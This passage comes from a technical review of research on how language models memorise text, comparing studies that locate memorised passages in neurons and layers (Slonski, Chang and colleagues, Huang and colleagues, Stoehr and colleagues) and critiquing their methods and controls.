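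Zhang and colleagues checked this signal by measuring how much a token's probability rose when its sequence was included in training. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, ω from a pair of smaller models ranked tokens that gained from exposure above other tokens 95% of the time. Ranking by confidence did so 48% of the time, about as often as guessing would. In an exploratory test on predictable text outside the training data, confidence gave false alarms 16.5% of the time and ω gave none. Zhang and colleagues caution that a high ω can also come from legitimate learning. Nobody appears to have tested Slonski's neurons in this way, though doing so would help considerably in separating memory from familiarity.

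### Units with more than one role

Slonski's search also found units that separate memorised from new text for other reasons. One is unit 1668, a coordinate of the residual stream that Slonski calls a neuron, although it is not part of an MLP. It was consistently among the best coordinates for separating memorised from new tokens, so a search based on Cohen's d alone would have ranked it near the top.

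From layer 4 onwards, however, unit 1668 is lower whenever the model is certain of the next token, whether it is reciting, copying, finishing a word or recalling a fact. At layer 13, its correlation with the probability of the model's top prediction is about −0.7, so it accounts for roughly half of the variation in that probability. Ablation showed that the model uses entropy neurons to set confidence, but this correlation doesn't show that later layers use unit 1668 in the same way. Still, holding the unit at a constant value could affect predictions on all kinds of text.

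Neuron 5422, in the MLP of layer 11, separates memorised from new tokens, but its values on the word "the" form their own cluster, within which memorised and new tokens are again separated. Suppose the neuron's value is about −4 on most memorised tokens and 0 on most new ones, but −1 on a memorised "the" and 3 on a new one. A cut-off at −2 would work for most words but misclassify every memorised "the" as new. Raising the cut-off to 1 would fix this but misclassify most new tokens of other words as memorised.

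Slonski found other neurons with similar clusters for words such as "an", "to" and "for", and suggests that activations are relative values whose meaning depends on the token. This would also make the average activation a poor replacement value in mean ablation. In the example, the average over all new text would be close to 0, which is normal for most new tokens but three units too low for a new "the".

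### Weakening the signal

To find out whether the signal affects recall, Slonski used the probes to change the model's activations as it ran. If u is the direction in which the probe reads memorisation, scaled to length 1, the intervention replaces an activation vector h with

h − α(h · u)²u

The squared term makes the correction grow quickly with the strength of the signal. With α at 0.1, a component of 4 along u shrinks by 1.6, while a component of 1 shrinks by only 0.1. Because the signal is present in many layers, Slonski needed a separate α for each place in the model and found the values with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and recombines its best results so far.

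The intervention raised the loss on memorised passages to about the level of new ones and left the loss on new passages almost unchanged. Given "one day live in a" from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, the model normally predicts "nation". After the intervention, its top choices were "house" (22%), "place" (11%) and "world" (6%), so it still produced sensible English.

Slonski measured the side effects only by the loss on the matched new passages and with examples like this one. Keeping that loss unchanged was also one of the two goals of the search for α, so it is not an independent check. Slonski gives no results for factual questions, computer code or other languages. The side effects could be substantial. When Zhang and colleagues used a different activation-based method on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the share of test passages that the model reproduced fell from 89.31%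 to 6.96%, but its perplexity on held-out text rose from 19.46 to 29.15, equivalent to an increase of 0.4 in the loss.

Slonski argues that the intervention's success shows that the probes found features with a causal role in memorisation. But many disturbances can stop a model from reciting. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B for the opening lines of 40 well-known books while pushing its activations along randomly chosen SAE features. Strong pushes sharply reduced the overlap with the real openings at every layer they tried, and no particular feature stood out. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* likewise found that models recovered less well from random noise on memorised sequences than on other text. The paper presents this as a sign of specialised components,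 but exact recitation may just be easy to disrupt.

Slonski's result is still more selective than random disruption. In the study by Suri and colleagues, the perplexity of Gemma's paraphrases averaged 1.9 times its normal value, while the new passages in Slonski's study were almost unaffected. The signal therefore probably plays some part in recitation. A comparison with random directions, tuned with the same search and goals, would show how much of the effect is due to the probe's direction.

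### Choosing between a learned answer and a worked-out one

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, also claim to separate memorisation from other behaviour, but they define memorisation differently. They count an answer as memorised if the model learned it in training and it is wrong in the current context, and as generalisation if the model works out the correct answer from the context. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch and fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on two artificial tasks.

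In the colour task, the prompt might state that Vicky and Rose are eagles and that Rose is crimson, then ask for Vicky's colour. The context implies crimson, but if the training data tied Vicky to red, "red" is the memorised answer. In the addition task, the model adds four numbers, but when the last two were one of ten particular pairs, the training data gave a meaningless code instead of the sum.

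The researchers stopped training while the models still gave both kinds of answer. They looked for pairs of nearly identical prompts that produced different behaviour, such as prompts that differed only in the order of the statements or of the first two numbers. This is a tighter control than Slonski's, because the two prompts in a pair contain the same words or numbers. The average activations in each pair were similar in early layers and diverged in later ones.

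Huang, Fu and colleagues steered the model by shifting the units most correlated with the behaviour, in proportion to the difference between each unit's two averages. The table gives the share of cases in which this produced the intended switch. "Retrained" means they fine-tuned Llama again from a different random start but reused the units they had already found.

| Model and task | From memorised to worked-out answer | From worked-out to memorised answer |
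|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, colours | 83.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-2, addition | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| Llama, colours | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| Llama, addition | 92.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama retrained, colours | 62.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama retrained, addition | 77.1% | 57.4% |
| Llama, colours, using units found on addition | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama, addition, using units found on colours | 15.4% | 9.3% |

The random shifts are a weak control because they never produced either kind of answer, so they evidently broke the model's ability to do the task. Their size ranged up to the largest shift in the real intervention, so they may have been bigger on average. The retraining test is also limited. It changed only a small set of added weights and left the original Llama model frozen, so it doesn't show that the same units would matter in a model retrained from scratch.

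The last row of the table is the biggest problem for general memorisation neurons. Units that distinguished memorised from worked-out colours were nearly useless for making the same distinction in addition. They may represent the choice between two answers in one task rather than memorisation in general. The addition task also blurs the distinction it is meant to test, because a model that gives the code when the first two numbers are new has applied a learned rule to an unfamiliar problem.

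These units also aren't individual neurons, because Huang, Fu and colleagues recorded activations after the MLP, not inside it. A difference in average activation doesn't show that separate units handle the two behaviours, since a unit that averages 2 during one and 3 during the other is active during both. Such shared units would match the overlap that *Reason to Rote* describes.

No published study seems to have repeated Slonski's experiment on another model. The closest is *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025), which compared 30 prompts that required factual recall with 30 that required reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about a third of MLP neurons had an absolute Cohen's d above 1 and passed a strict significance test. Disabling the layers, attention heads and neurons associated with recall lowered recall by 15% and reasoning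 by 2%. Disabling random components lowered both by 2%.

This supports some separation between recall and reasoning, but in the recall task the model named facts, such as the capital of France, rather than reciting passages. The reasoning prompts included translation puzzles in languages the model hardly knew, so some of the neurons may have responded to the kind of text rather than to the task. A criterion that a third of all neurons meet is also too loose to identify the few worth editing.

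### Signalling recall and storing a passage

A neuron can detect memorised text perfectly without storing any of it. Its output vector is fixed, so if it has the same activation on every memorised token, it makes the same contribution each time. But the correct next word differs between passages. In King's speech, "live in a" is followed by "nation", while in the Gettysburg Address, "conceived in" is followed by "Liberty". One vector cannot favour the right word in both places, so the information that distinguishes the passages must come from something other than this neuron.

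Such a neuron could still control recall, as the German neuron in the smallest Pythia controls the completion of German phrases. Setting its activation to zero might then stop the model from reciting many passages, while leaving intact whatever distinguishes one passage from another. Neuron 6181 doesn't seem suited even to this general role, because it is already almost inactive on memorised text. Setting its activation to zero should barely affect recitation, and any damage would mainly affect new text.

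The best place to detect a signal can also differ from the best place to edit the model. Eichin and colleagues studied the same 1-billion-parameter Pythia and found that memorised passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers throughout training, whereas Slonski's best neuron is in layer 10 (layers are numbered 0 to 15). Slonski used a single direction both to detect that the model is likely to recite and to change its prediction. Zhang and colleagues use a separate direction for each task, since the best direction for one need not be the best for the other.

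A ranking like Slonski's would also miss a neuron that fires only on one memorised passage. Suppose its activation is 10 on every token of that passage and 0 on everything else. The average passage supplied 50 of the 5,000 memorised tokens, so the neuron's mean activation would be 0.1 on memorised text and 0 on new text. The standard deviations would be about 1 and 0, which gives a pooled value of about 0.7 and a Cohen's d of only 0.14. Doubling the activation would double both the mean and the standard deviation, so a stronger response would not raise d.

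## Finding the neurons behind one memorised passage

To find neurons used for only one passage, a researcher has to measure how much each neuron contributes to reproducing that passage. Chang and colleagues compared five ways of doing this in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. They scored every MLP neuron with each method, then selected the same percentage of top-scoring neurons in each layer. Ranking neurons from all layers together worked less well overall, because every method gave its highest scores to neurons in the lowest layers and few were selected from the upper ones.

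### Five ways to score a neuron

The simplest score is activation size:

score_i = (1/T) Σ_t |a_i,t| × ‖v_i‖

T is the number of tokens in the suffix, a_i,t is neuron i's activation when the model predicts token t, and ‖v_i‖ is the length of that neuron's output vector. The score measures how much the neuron adds to the residual stream, but not whether this makes the correct token more likely. It therefore favours neurons with large outputs, including any that are active on all text.

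Zeroing neurons one at a time measures their effect directly. If L is the model's average loss on the suffix, then

score_i = L(with neuron i at zero) − L

This favours neurons that no other neuron can replace. It is also extremely slow because the model has to process the passage again for every neuron.

Integrated gradients replaces these separate runs with a calculation for a whole layer. If a is the list of the layer's activations and p(αa) is the probability of the correct token when all of them are multiplied by α, the score is

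score_i = a_i ∫₀¹ ∂p(αa)/∂a_i dα

averaged over the suffix. In practice, the researchers raised α from 0 to 1 in 20 steps and added up each neuron's effect along the way. Measuring the effect only at the normal activations could be misleading. On a memorised passage the model is already almost certain of the next token, so a small change to any neuron makes hardly any difference. The method favours neurons that raise the correct token's probability as the layer switches on, and it divides the credit among neurons that do the same job.

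The last two methods come from pruning, which shrinks a network by removing parts it can do without. Slimming multiplies each neuron's activation by a mask value m_i between 0 and 1. It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the masks to minimise

L(masked model) + λ Σ_i m_i

The second term pushes every mask towards zero, with a strength set by λ. A neuron's mask, which becomes its score, stays high only if the neuron is needed to reproduce the passage. Many masks end up between 0 and 1, which is a drawback because the researchers later either remove a neuron or leave it alone.

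Hard Concrete avoids most of these intermediate values. During training, it draws each mask at random from a gradually adjusted distribution. It stretches the drawn value to a range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so many masks are exactly 0 or 1. It penalises the expected number of nonzero masks rather than the sum of the masks. Both pruning methods favour groups of neurons that can together reproduce the passage, and Hard Concrete favours the smallest such group.

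The differences matter most when neurons can replace each other. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 1, and the probability of the correct token is A + B, capped at 1, so either neuron alone is enough to produce the maximum probability. The table shows how each method would score these neurons, and how long it took Chang and colleagues to score every neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia for one passage.

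| Method | Time for one passage | Scores for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 0.3 seconds | Equal, if their output vectors have the same length |
| Slimming | 12 seconds | Any two values that add up to 1 |
| Hard Concrete | 1 minute | One high and one low |
| Integrated gradients | 43 minutes | 0.5 each |
| Zeroing one at a time | 8.5 hours | 0 each |

Zeroing neurons one at a time misses both, although removing both would reduce the probability to zero. Hard Concrete finds one of them, but removing only that one would change nothing. Removing a group of neurons that is enough to recite a passage therefore does not always stop the recitation.

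The five formulas use only the target passage, so they don't lower the score of a neuron that the model also depends on for other passages or for ordinary grammar.

### Recovering a sentence from known weights

Nobody knows which neurons a naturally memorised passage depends on, so Chang and colleagues first created memories in known neurons. They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which the models could not have seen in training. For each sentence, they started with a fresh copy of the model, chose 0.1% of its neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the loss on the sentence fell below 0.05. They then measured recall, the share of the altered neurons that each method found.

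The table gives the results for the two Pythia models when each method selected either 0.5% of neurons or 0.1%, the share the researchers had altered. Zeroing was too slow to run on the larger model.

| Method | 2.8B model, 0.1% selected | 2.8B model, 0.5% selected | 6.9B model, 0.1% selected | 6.9B model, 0.5% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 48.5% | 86.7% | 46.4% | 82.3% |
| Slimming | 48.3% | 73.9% | 48.5% | 71.0% |
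| Zeroing one at a time | 16.5% | 26.6% | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 18.0% | 30.2% | 29.3% | 39.6% |
| Activation size | 21.6% | 52.5% | 34.0% | 59.5% |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

All five methods do far better than chance, and the pruning methods do best, but even they select many neurons that the researchers had not altered. In the larger model, the researchers altered about 524 neurons (0.1%). Hard Concrete finds about 243 of these when it selects the same number of neurons. When it selects 0.5%, or about 2,621 neurons, it finds about 431 of the altered ones, but roughly 2,190 of those it selects are unaltered.

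Some of those choices may not be mistakes, because a definition contains ordinary words and grammar that the unaltered neurons presumably still help to predict. Conversely, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some altered neurons may contribute nothing to the memory. When they altered 1% of the neurons instead of 0.1%, recall was lower, possibly because the information was less concentrated.

The test also differs from ordinary training. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that Chang and colleagues trained the chosen weights on the new sentence alone. In ordinary training, those weights would also have to keep working for other text. The injection also changes only the neurons' output vectors. Their input vectors stay the same, so the altered neurons probably still fire on much the same text as before, and none becomes a dedicated detector for the sentence.

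### Removing neurons and measuring what the model forgets

Chang and colleagues' other test uses passages that the models memorised during their original training. For each Pythia model, they used 500 passages, each with a 32-token prefix and a 48-token suffix. They set the selected neurons to zero and measured the effect on the target passage, the other memorised passages and a random sample of text.

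They measured forgetting in two ways. Accuracy is the share of suffix tokens for which the model's most probable prediction is correct. At each step the model receives the true preceding tokens, so one mistake doesn't affect later predictions. Edit distance is the number of character edits needed to turn the model's predictions into the true suffix. If the model predicts "158" when the true token is "159", accuracy counts the whole token as wrong, but the edit distance is only 1.

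The table shows the average changes in the 6.9-billion-parameter model after the researchers removed 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest. They excluded that layer because removing its neurons damaged all memorised text.

| Method | Target accuracy (points) | Target edit distance | Other passages' accuracy (points) | Other passages' edit distance | Perplexity on random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
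| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | +109.9 | −14.7 | +32.6 | +0.52 |
| Slimming | −48.7 | +92.1 | −11.3 | +23.6 | +0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | +57.8 | −4.9 | +11.5 | +0.37 |
| Activation size | −26.8 | +51.5 | −8.1 | +17.2 | +0.45 |
| Random choice | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.02 |

With Hard Concrete, accuracy on the target fell from nearly 100% to about 42%, or 20 of the 48 tokens. The share of the memory that survived may be smaller, because a model can guess many tokens without having memorised anything. The 7-billion-parameter model in Pochinkov and colleagues' ablation study normally predicted 60% of next tokens correctly. A comparison with similar but unfamiliar passages would show how much of the remaining accuracy is guesswork, but Chang and colleagues did not report one.

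The same neurons also matter for other memorised passages. Removing them lowered recall of those passages by an average of 14.7 percentage points, or about seven tokens per suffix, compared with 0.1 points for random neurons. Seven wrong tokens would make a passage fail any exact-match test, so deleting one passage this way could disrupt the recitation of many others. The effect on random text was smaller, with perplexity rising from 5.24 to about 5.76, which adds roughly 0.09 to the loss.

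The size of the deletion affects this trade-off. When the researchers removed only 0.1% of neurons with Hard Concrete, the target lost 29.2 points and the others 3.8. Removing five times as many neurons doubled the forgetting but nearly quadrupled the damage to other passages. In the table, integrated gradients damages other passages much less than Hard Concrete, but it also removes less of the target. The two methods are much closer at a similar level of forgetting. When integrated gradients removed 0.5% of neurons, the target lost 32.3 points and the others 4.9, slightly worse than Hard Concrete's result with 0.1%. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the same comparison favours integrated gradients, with other passages losing 2.1 points against 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

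Choosing neurons by zeroing them one at a time did surprisingly badly, given that the test also zeroes neurons. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, zeroing the neurons chosen this way reduced target accuracy by 25.9 points, compared with 53.2 for those chosen by Hard Concrete. Chang and colleagues conclude that the effects of removing neurons individually don't reliably predict the effect of removing many at once. This would happen if many neurons could replace each other, as A and B do in the example. The pruning methods probably do better because they adjust all the masks together.

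Chang and colleagues conclude that their two tests rank the methods in the same order, with activation size last. The overall pattern supports this, but not every result does. Activation size beats integrated gradients in the injection results for the Pythia models above, but in the deletion test on the larger model it removes less of the target than integrated gradients and does more damage to other passages. One possible reason is that large activations help reveal where researchers have altered a model, but in an unaltered model they also occur in neurons used for all kinds of text.

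The deletion test uses only zero ablation, which can overstate the importance of always-active neurons and so could exaggerate the overlap between passages. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try mean ablation.

### Which passages share neurons

An average drop of 14.7 points could mean that accuracy falls slightly on every other passage or sharply on a few. To look for a pattern, Chang and colleagues examined the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, for which they had gathered 105 memorised texts by hand, including quotations, poems, software licences, lists and addresses. For each text, they removed the neurons that Hard Concrete selected and recorded the change in accuracy on each of the others.

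The damage tended to affect related texts. Removing the neurons for one postal address substantially reduced accuracy on other addresses. Removing the neurons for poems, Shakespeare or the Bible also affected the other two, and a small set of neurons appeared to be used for both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. The other localisation methods produced similar patterns.

This may be because the methods fail to separate neurons that belong to different texts, or because the model really uses the same neurons for related texts. Chang and colleagues leave the question open. They did find several web pages that contained famous quotations from different poems and books, so the model may have learned some of these texts together.

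The deletion results suggest that the passages share some neurons. Removing the neurons that Hard Concrete selected damaged other passages, whereas removing irrelevant neurons would have done little harm, so the model uses at least some of the selected neurons for those passages. But the target may not need all of them, because the selection could include neurons that serve only another address.

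Whether the sharing is a problem depends on the purpose of the deletion. A developer who wants to stop a model from reciting addresses might welcome an edit that affects them all, but someone who has to remove one private address while keeping a company's public one needs more precision than any of these methods provides.

### Discarding neurons that recur

One way to handle neurons that appear in the results for many passages is to discard them. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, use this kind of filter with Meta's Llama 2 7B. They make each question multiple-choice, ask the model for only the letter of the answer, and use integrated gradients to score each neuron's contribution to that letter. For each question, they list the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.

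They then multiply each score by a weight that falls as the neuron appears on more lists:

weight = log(N / (n + 1))

N is the number of questions and n is the number whose lists include the neuron. With 100 questions, a neuron has a weight of 3.9 if it is on one list, 1.2 if it is on 29, and zero if it is on 99. The last step takes the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each question and discards any that appear on more than 30% of the lists, which leaves about 13 to 15 neurons on average.

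To test the selection, they doubled the neurons' activations or set them to zero and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average change on related questions divided by the average change on unrelated ones, so a higher number means a more specific effect. One set of questions covers six school subjects, and the other covers facts, such as birthplaces, in six languages.

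| Selection | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, set to zero | Languages, doubled | Languages, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without the weight | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Weighted scores, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Weighted scores, common neurons discarded | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

The filter makes the effect much more specific, but a ratio can improve even when the edit becomes weaker. If an intervention changes related answers by 20% and unrelated ones by 10%, the ratio is 2. If filtering reduces these changes to 10% and 1%, the ratio rises to 10, although the effect on related answers has halved. In a separate test, setting the filtered neurons to zero flipped the model's answers to only 18.2% of the subject questions and 24.8% of the language questions, so most answers evidently didn't depend on these neurons alone.

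To see what the discarded neurons do, Chen and colleagues projected their output vectors onto the vocabulary. Some neurons promote option letters such as "B" and "C", and these are worth discarding because the letters come from the multiple-choice format. Others promote "in", "and" and "to", the names of months, or punctuation. These tokens may be irrelevant to choosing between four answers, but a model must put them in the right places to recite a paragraph. The paper's title mentions "long-form texts", but its method never tests whether the model can write out the answer.

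If shared neurons help the model recite a passage, filtering them out may leave too few neurons for deletion to stop the recitation. Suppose that a wrong token would lead the correct one by 3 logits if both shared and passage-specific neurons were silent, and that each group adds 4 logits to the correct token. The correct token then normally leads by 5. Removing only the passage-specific neurons reduces its lead to 1, so the model still recites it. Removing the shared neurons as well would stop the recitation, but would also affect everything else they support. The filtered list can therefore be safer to delete while omitting neurons that contribute to the recitation.

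The filter's results also depend on which other texts the researcher includes. Suppose the collection has 500 memorised passages, ten of which are poems. A neuron that helps with all ten poems would appear on only 2% of the lists and survive a 30% cut-off, yet deleting it to remove one poem could damage the other nine. For a memorised poem, the comparison set should therefore consist mainly of other poems. Chen and colleagues found that even after filtering, the neurons selected for different school subjects overlapped by 35% to 49%, while those for different languages overlapped by 2% to 13%.

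### Whether a successful edit shows where text is stored

If editing certain neurons stops a model from reciting a passage, that does not necessarily mean those neurons stored it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) challenged this kind of inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by testing whether the layers that seem to hold a fact are the best ones to edit when changing it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

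The researchers locate the facts by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, but adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. They then copy the normal MLP outputs from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run. If this restores the probability to 0.4, the tracing effect of those layers is (0.4 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.43.

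They edited facts with ROME, which changes the output vectors of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured success by the increase in the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change.

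These figures are less decisive than they look because ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

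Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. For example, if the model's stored knowledge adds 3 to the logit of "Spain" after a prompt about the Autonomous University of Madrid, an edit in a different layer that adds 8 to the logit of "Sweden" will change the answer without removing the original contribution.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem when they tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. They used probes to choose 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. A simple edit worked much better on these heads than on random ones. But when they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen set, and nearly as well as training across the whole model. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found five that were each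 about as effective on their own, none of which the probes had rated highly.

Chang and colleagues argue that their deletion test avoids this problem, because setting a neuron to zero allows much less freedom than training new weights. Zeroing a neuron can remove the 3 it adds to "Spain", but can't add an arbitrary 8 to "Sweden". In their control, removing random neurons had almost no effect, which supports this argument. The deletion test still shows only that recitation depends on the selected neurons, not that they store the passage. The German neuron in the smallest Pythia, for example, affects many phrases that it doesn't store.

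Another possible reply is that researchers have been looking for the wrong kind of location. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components with the greatest effect on an answer from the earlier MLPs that look up the fact. For facts about athletes, it chose the lookup layers based on Nanda and colleagues' work on Pythia. Its hypothesis is that edits should target the lookup stage, because an edit that blocks only the later step of extracting the answer leaves the fact in the residual stream, and an attacker might retrieve it another way.

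Boglioni and colleagues provide more direct evidence that location matters. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with invented personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses. They divided the invented people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible parameters, while ordinary text could update all of them. They could then check whether unlearning methods, which are meant to remove information from a trained model, changed the parameters assigned to the details being removed.

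Existing methods often suppressed the details in the model's output, but they were highly imprecise about which parameters they changed, and attacks could bring the information back. When Boglioni and colleagues supplied the correct locations, even a simple gradient-based method erased the details well and made them harder for those attacks to recover. This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, because knowing the right location can help a great deal even if current methods for finding it are poor guides to editing.

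Boglioni and colleagues made the task easier by storing the details to be forgotten and the details to be retained in different parameters. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes where a model stores knowledge from how much structure that knowledge shares with what the model should keep. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that naturally memorised passages overlap considerably, so even a perfect list of the neurons behind one passage could consist largely of neurons the model also needs for other text.

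## Why memorised text shares neurons with ordinary language

Huang and colleagues trained pairs of Pythia models to compare how a model behaves after seeing a passage with how it would have behaved without seeing it. Researchers need this comparison to measure how much of a memorised passage a model rebuilds with its general language abilities.

### Adding passages to Pythia's training

Two copies of a saved checkpoint continued training on the same data in the same order, except that new passages, each repeated at regular intervals, replaced a few stretches of the treatment model's data. The control model was not trained on these passages, so any difference in how the two models handle them comes from the treatment model's training on them.

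The researchers collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from news, Wikipedia, code, scientific papers and novels. All were more recent than the Pile, and none shared more than 50 consecutive characters with it. They also shuffled the tokens of each passage to see how well the models could memorise text without grammar or meaning. To measure memorisation, they prompted the model with stretches of 8 to 64 tokens from a passage and recorded its longest correct continuation.

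A single exposure had little effect. When the 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained on a passage once, in a batch of 128 examples, it could reproduce only about 12 tokens on average at its best, or 5 if the passage was shuffled. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024 examples, which would have weakened the effect of one passage further.

Evidence from the model's original training supports the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues took a 16-token sample from each of 2,500 passages that the model had memorised during that training. Of these samples, 94% occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, or about 20 times in the whole dataset. Most of the exceptions were the templates and variants of common text mentioned earlier.

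Models that were better at predicting ordinary text also memorised more. Huang and colleagues added the passages to training from step 1,000, 10,000 or 80,000, and found that the later checkpoints memorised longer stretches after the same number of exposures. The 2.8-billion-parameter model memorised more after 20 exposures than the 160-million-parameter one did after 40.

At all but one checkpoint, the models also memorised the original passages better than the shuffled ones. This counts against the idea that a model mainly stores a passage under an unusual combination of tokens, because shuffled text is full of such combinations and should then be easier to memorise. But grammar can't be the whole explanation, since later checkpoints were also better than earlier ones at memorising shuffled text. Huang and colleagues suggest that models learn a general way to store arbitrary strings by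 seeing web addresses, identification codes and the digits of π in training.

### Which tokens depend on the prefix

If a model stored a passage as a single unit and retrieved it on recognising the prefix, every token of the recitation should depend on that recognition. To test this, Huang and colleagues intervened before the model predicted each token. They replaced the residual stream vector at one prefix position, in one layer, with the vector from an unrelated text, and repeated this for every position and layer. They counted a token as dependent on the prefix if at least one replacement reliably changed it.

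Many tokens in the memorised text did not depend on the prefix that prompted the recitation. In the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book, the Dursleys are "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The word "thank" depends on the earlier part of the sentence, but once the model has produced "thank", no single replacement in the original prefix stops it from producing "you". The share of tokens that depended on the prefix fell as the recitation went on. Later tokens often depended on grammar instead, such as a closing bracket on the opening one or an object on its verb. In text without a clear structure, the memorised tokens depended on more of the prefix, especially its rarer tokens.

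Most of these dependencies involved states in the middle layers, which represent more than the token at their own position. This helps explain why a model can recite a passage after a prefix it never saw in training. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia completed the Harry Potter sentence correctly even when the prompt moved the Dursleys to Oak Street. It did not do so reliably, and produced a different sentence when the prompt changed "proud to say" to "glad to say".

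The test probably overestimates how many tokens are independent of the prefix. It replaces one position at a time, so if two prefix tokens carry the same information, replacing only one of them has no effect. A token could also depend on what the model memorised about the earlier part of the recitation rather than about the prefix. In both cases, the test would count the token as independent even though the model could not produce it using ordinary language skills.

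The control model provides a cleaner measure. It correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the treatment model had memorised, without training on any of the passages. Because some of those passages were shuffled, the share for normal text is probably higher. The results of Eichin and colleagues imply that, by step 10,000, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia correctly predicted over 40% of the tokens even in passages it never memorised. General language ability can therefore account for much of a recitation, but the rest requires something the model learned from the passage itself.

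### Running a memory through a model that lacks it

Even the tokens that the control model can't predict may depend mostly on neurons it has. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave both models the same prefix and copied internal states from the treatment model into the control model. If the control model then produces the memorised token, its own weights must be able to do the remaining computation.

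For the MLP in each layer, they compared three versions of this experiment:

- In the first, they copied the treatment model's residual stream from before the layer and its attention output, but the control model's MLP still read its own input. The share of memorised tokens that the control model produced is p_none.
- In the second, the control model's MLP read the treatment model's input. The share is p_in.
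- In the third, they copied the output of the treatment model's MLP too. The share is p_out.

They then calculated

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

If the three shares are 20%, 50% and 70%, R is 30/50 = 0.6. This means that, given the same input, the control model's MLP has 60% of the effect of the treatment model's MLP. The same calculation was done for attention.

Huang and colleagues tested the 12-layer, 160-million-parameter model on 2,000 tokens from 120 memorised passages, leaving out tokens that the control model could already predict. R was above 0.5 for most attention and MLP layers. Both models came from the same checkpoint, so an MLP that can help recall a passage with the control model's weights is using neurons that had no training on that passage. This is the most direct evidence that memorised passages rely on neurons for ordinary language.

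But R fell to about 0.3 in the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and in the attention of layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues think these components probably store memorised information. Their conclusion that memorisation doesn't come from specific weights is therefore stronger than their results support. The results suggest that a few layers change substantially while the rest of the model mostly does what it did before.

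Copying states at one layer made the control model produce one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. This suggests that no single state contains the whole passage and that the treatment model needs its altered weights again at each new token.

Huang and colleagues also continued training with part of the model frozen. When each passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, a model that could change only its MLPs memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as a fully trainable model. They conclude that MLPs are strictly necessary for memorisation, whereas the model can largely reuse its existing attention patterns. Capacity could explain part of this difference between MLPs and attention, because the MLPs contain 35% of this model's weights and the attention heads 17%. When passages appeared once in every 50,000 examples, training either part alone was not enough to memorise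 them.

### Early layers or late ones

Other researchers have tried to locate memorisation in fully trained models. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters and 12 layers and was also trained on the Pile. They collected 442 passages for which the model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly, and compared them with passages on which it made a mistake within the first 11 tokens.

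For each group, they calculated how much a tiny change to each weight would change the loss. These gradients were larger overall for the unmemorised passages, which the model predicts less well. But for memorised passages, a larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers, in both attention and MLPs.

An attention head in layer 1 that focuses on rare tokens stood out. Stoehr and colleagues found that the same tokens were often critical to the recitation. In one passage, replacing the word "email" with a random token reduced the correct part of the continuation from 50 tokens to 5, even though "email" was about 20 tokens before the continuation began. A head like this doesn't contain the passage, but it could give later neurons information about which passage the model is processing, because a rare word narrows down the possibilities far more than "the" does.

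Stoehr and colleagues then trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, aiming to disrupt the memorised passages and preserve the model's output on other passages. This worked better than training every weight, but training a random 0.1% did not work. Some weights therefore matter much more than others, even though they describe memorisation as spread over many layers and components.

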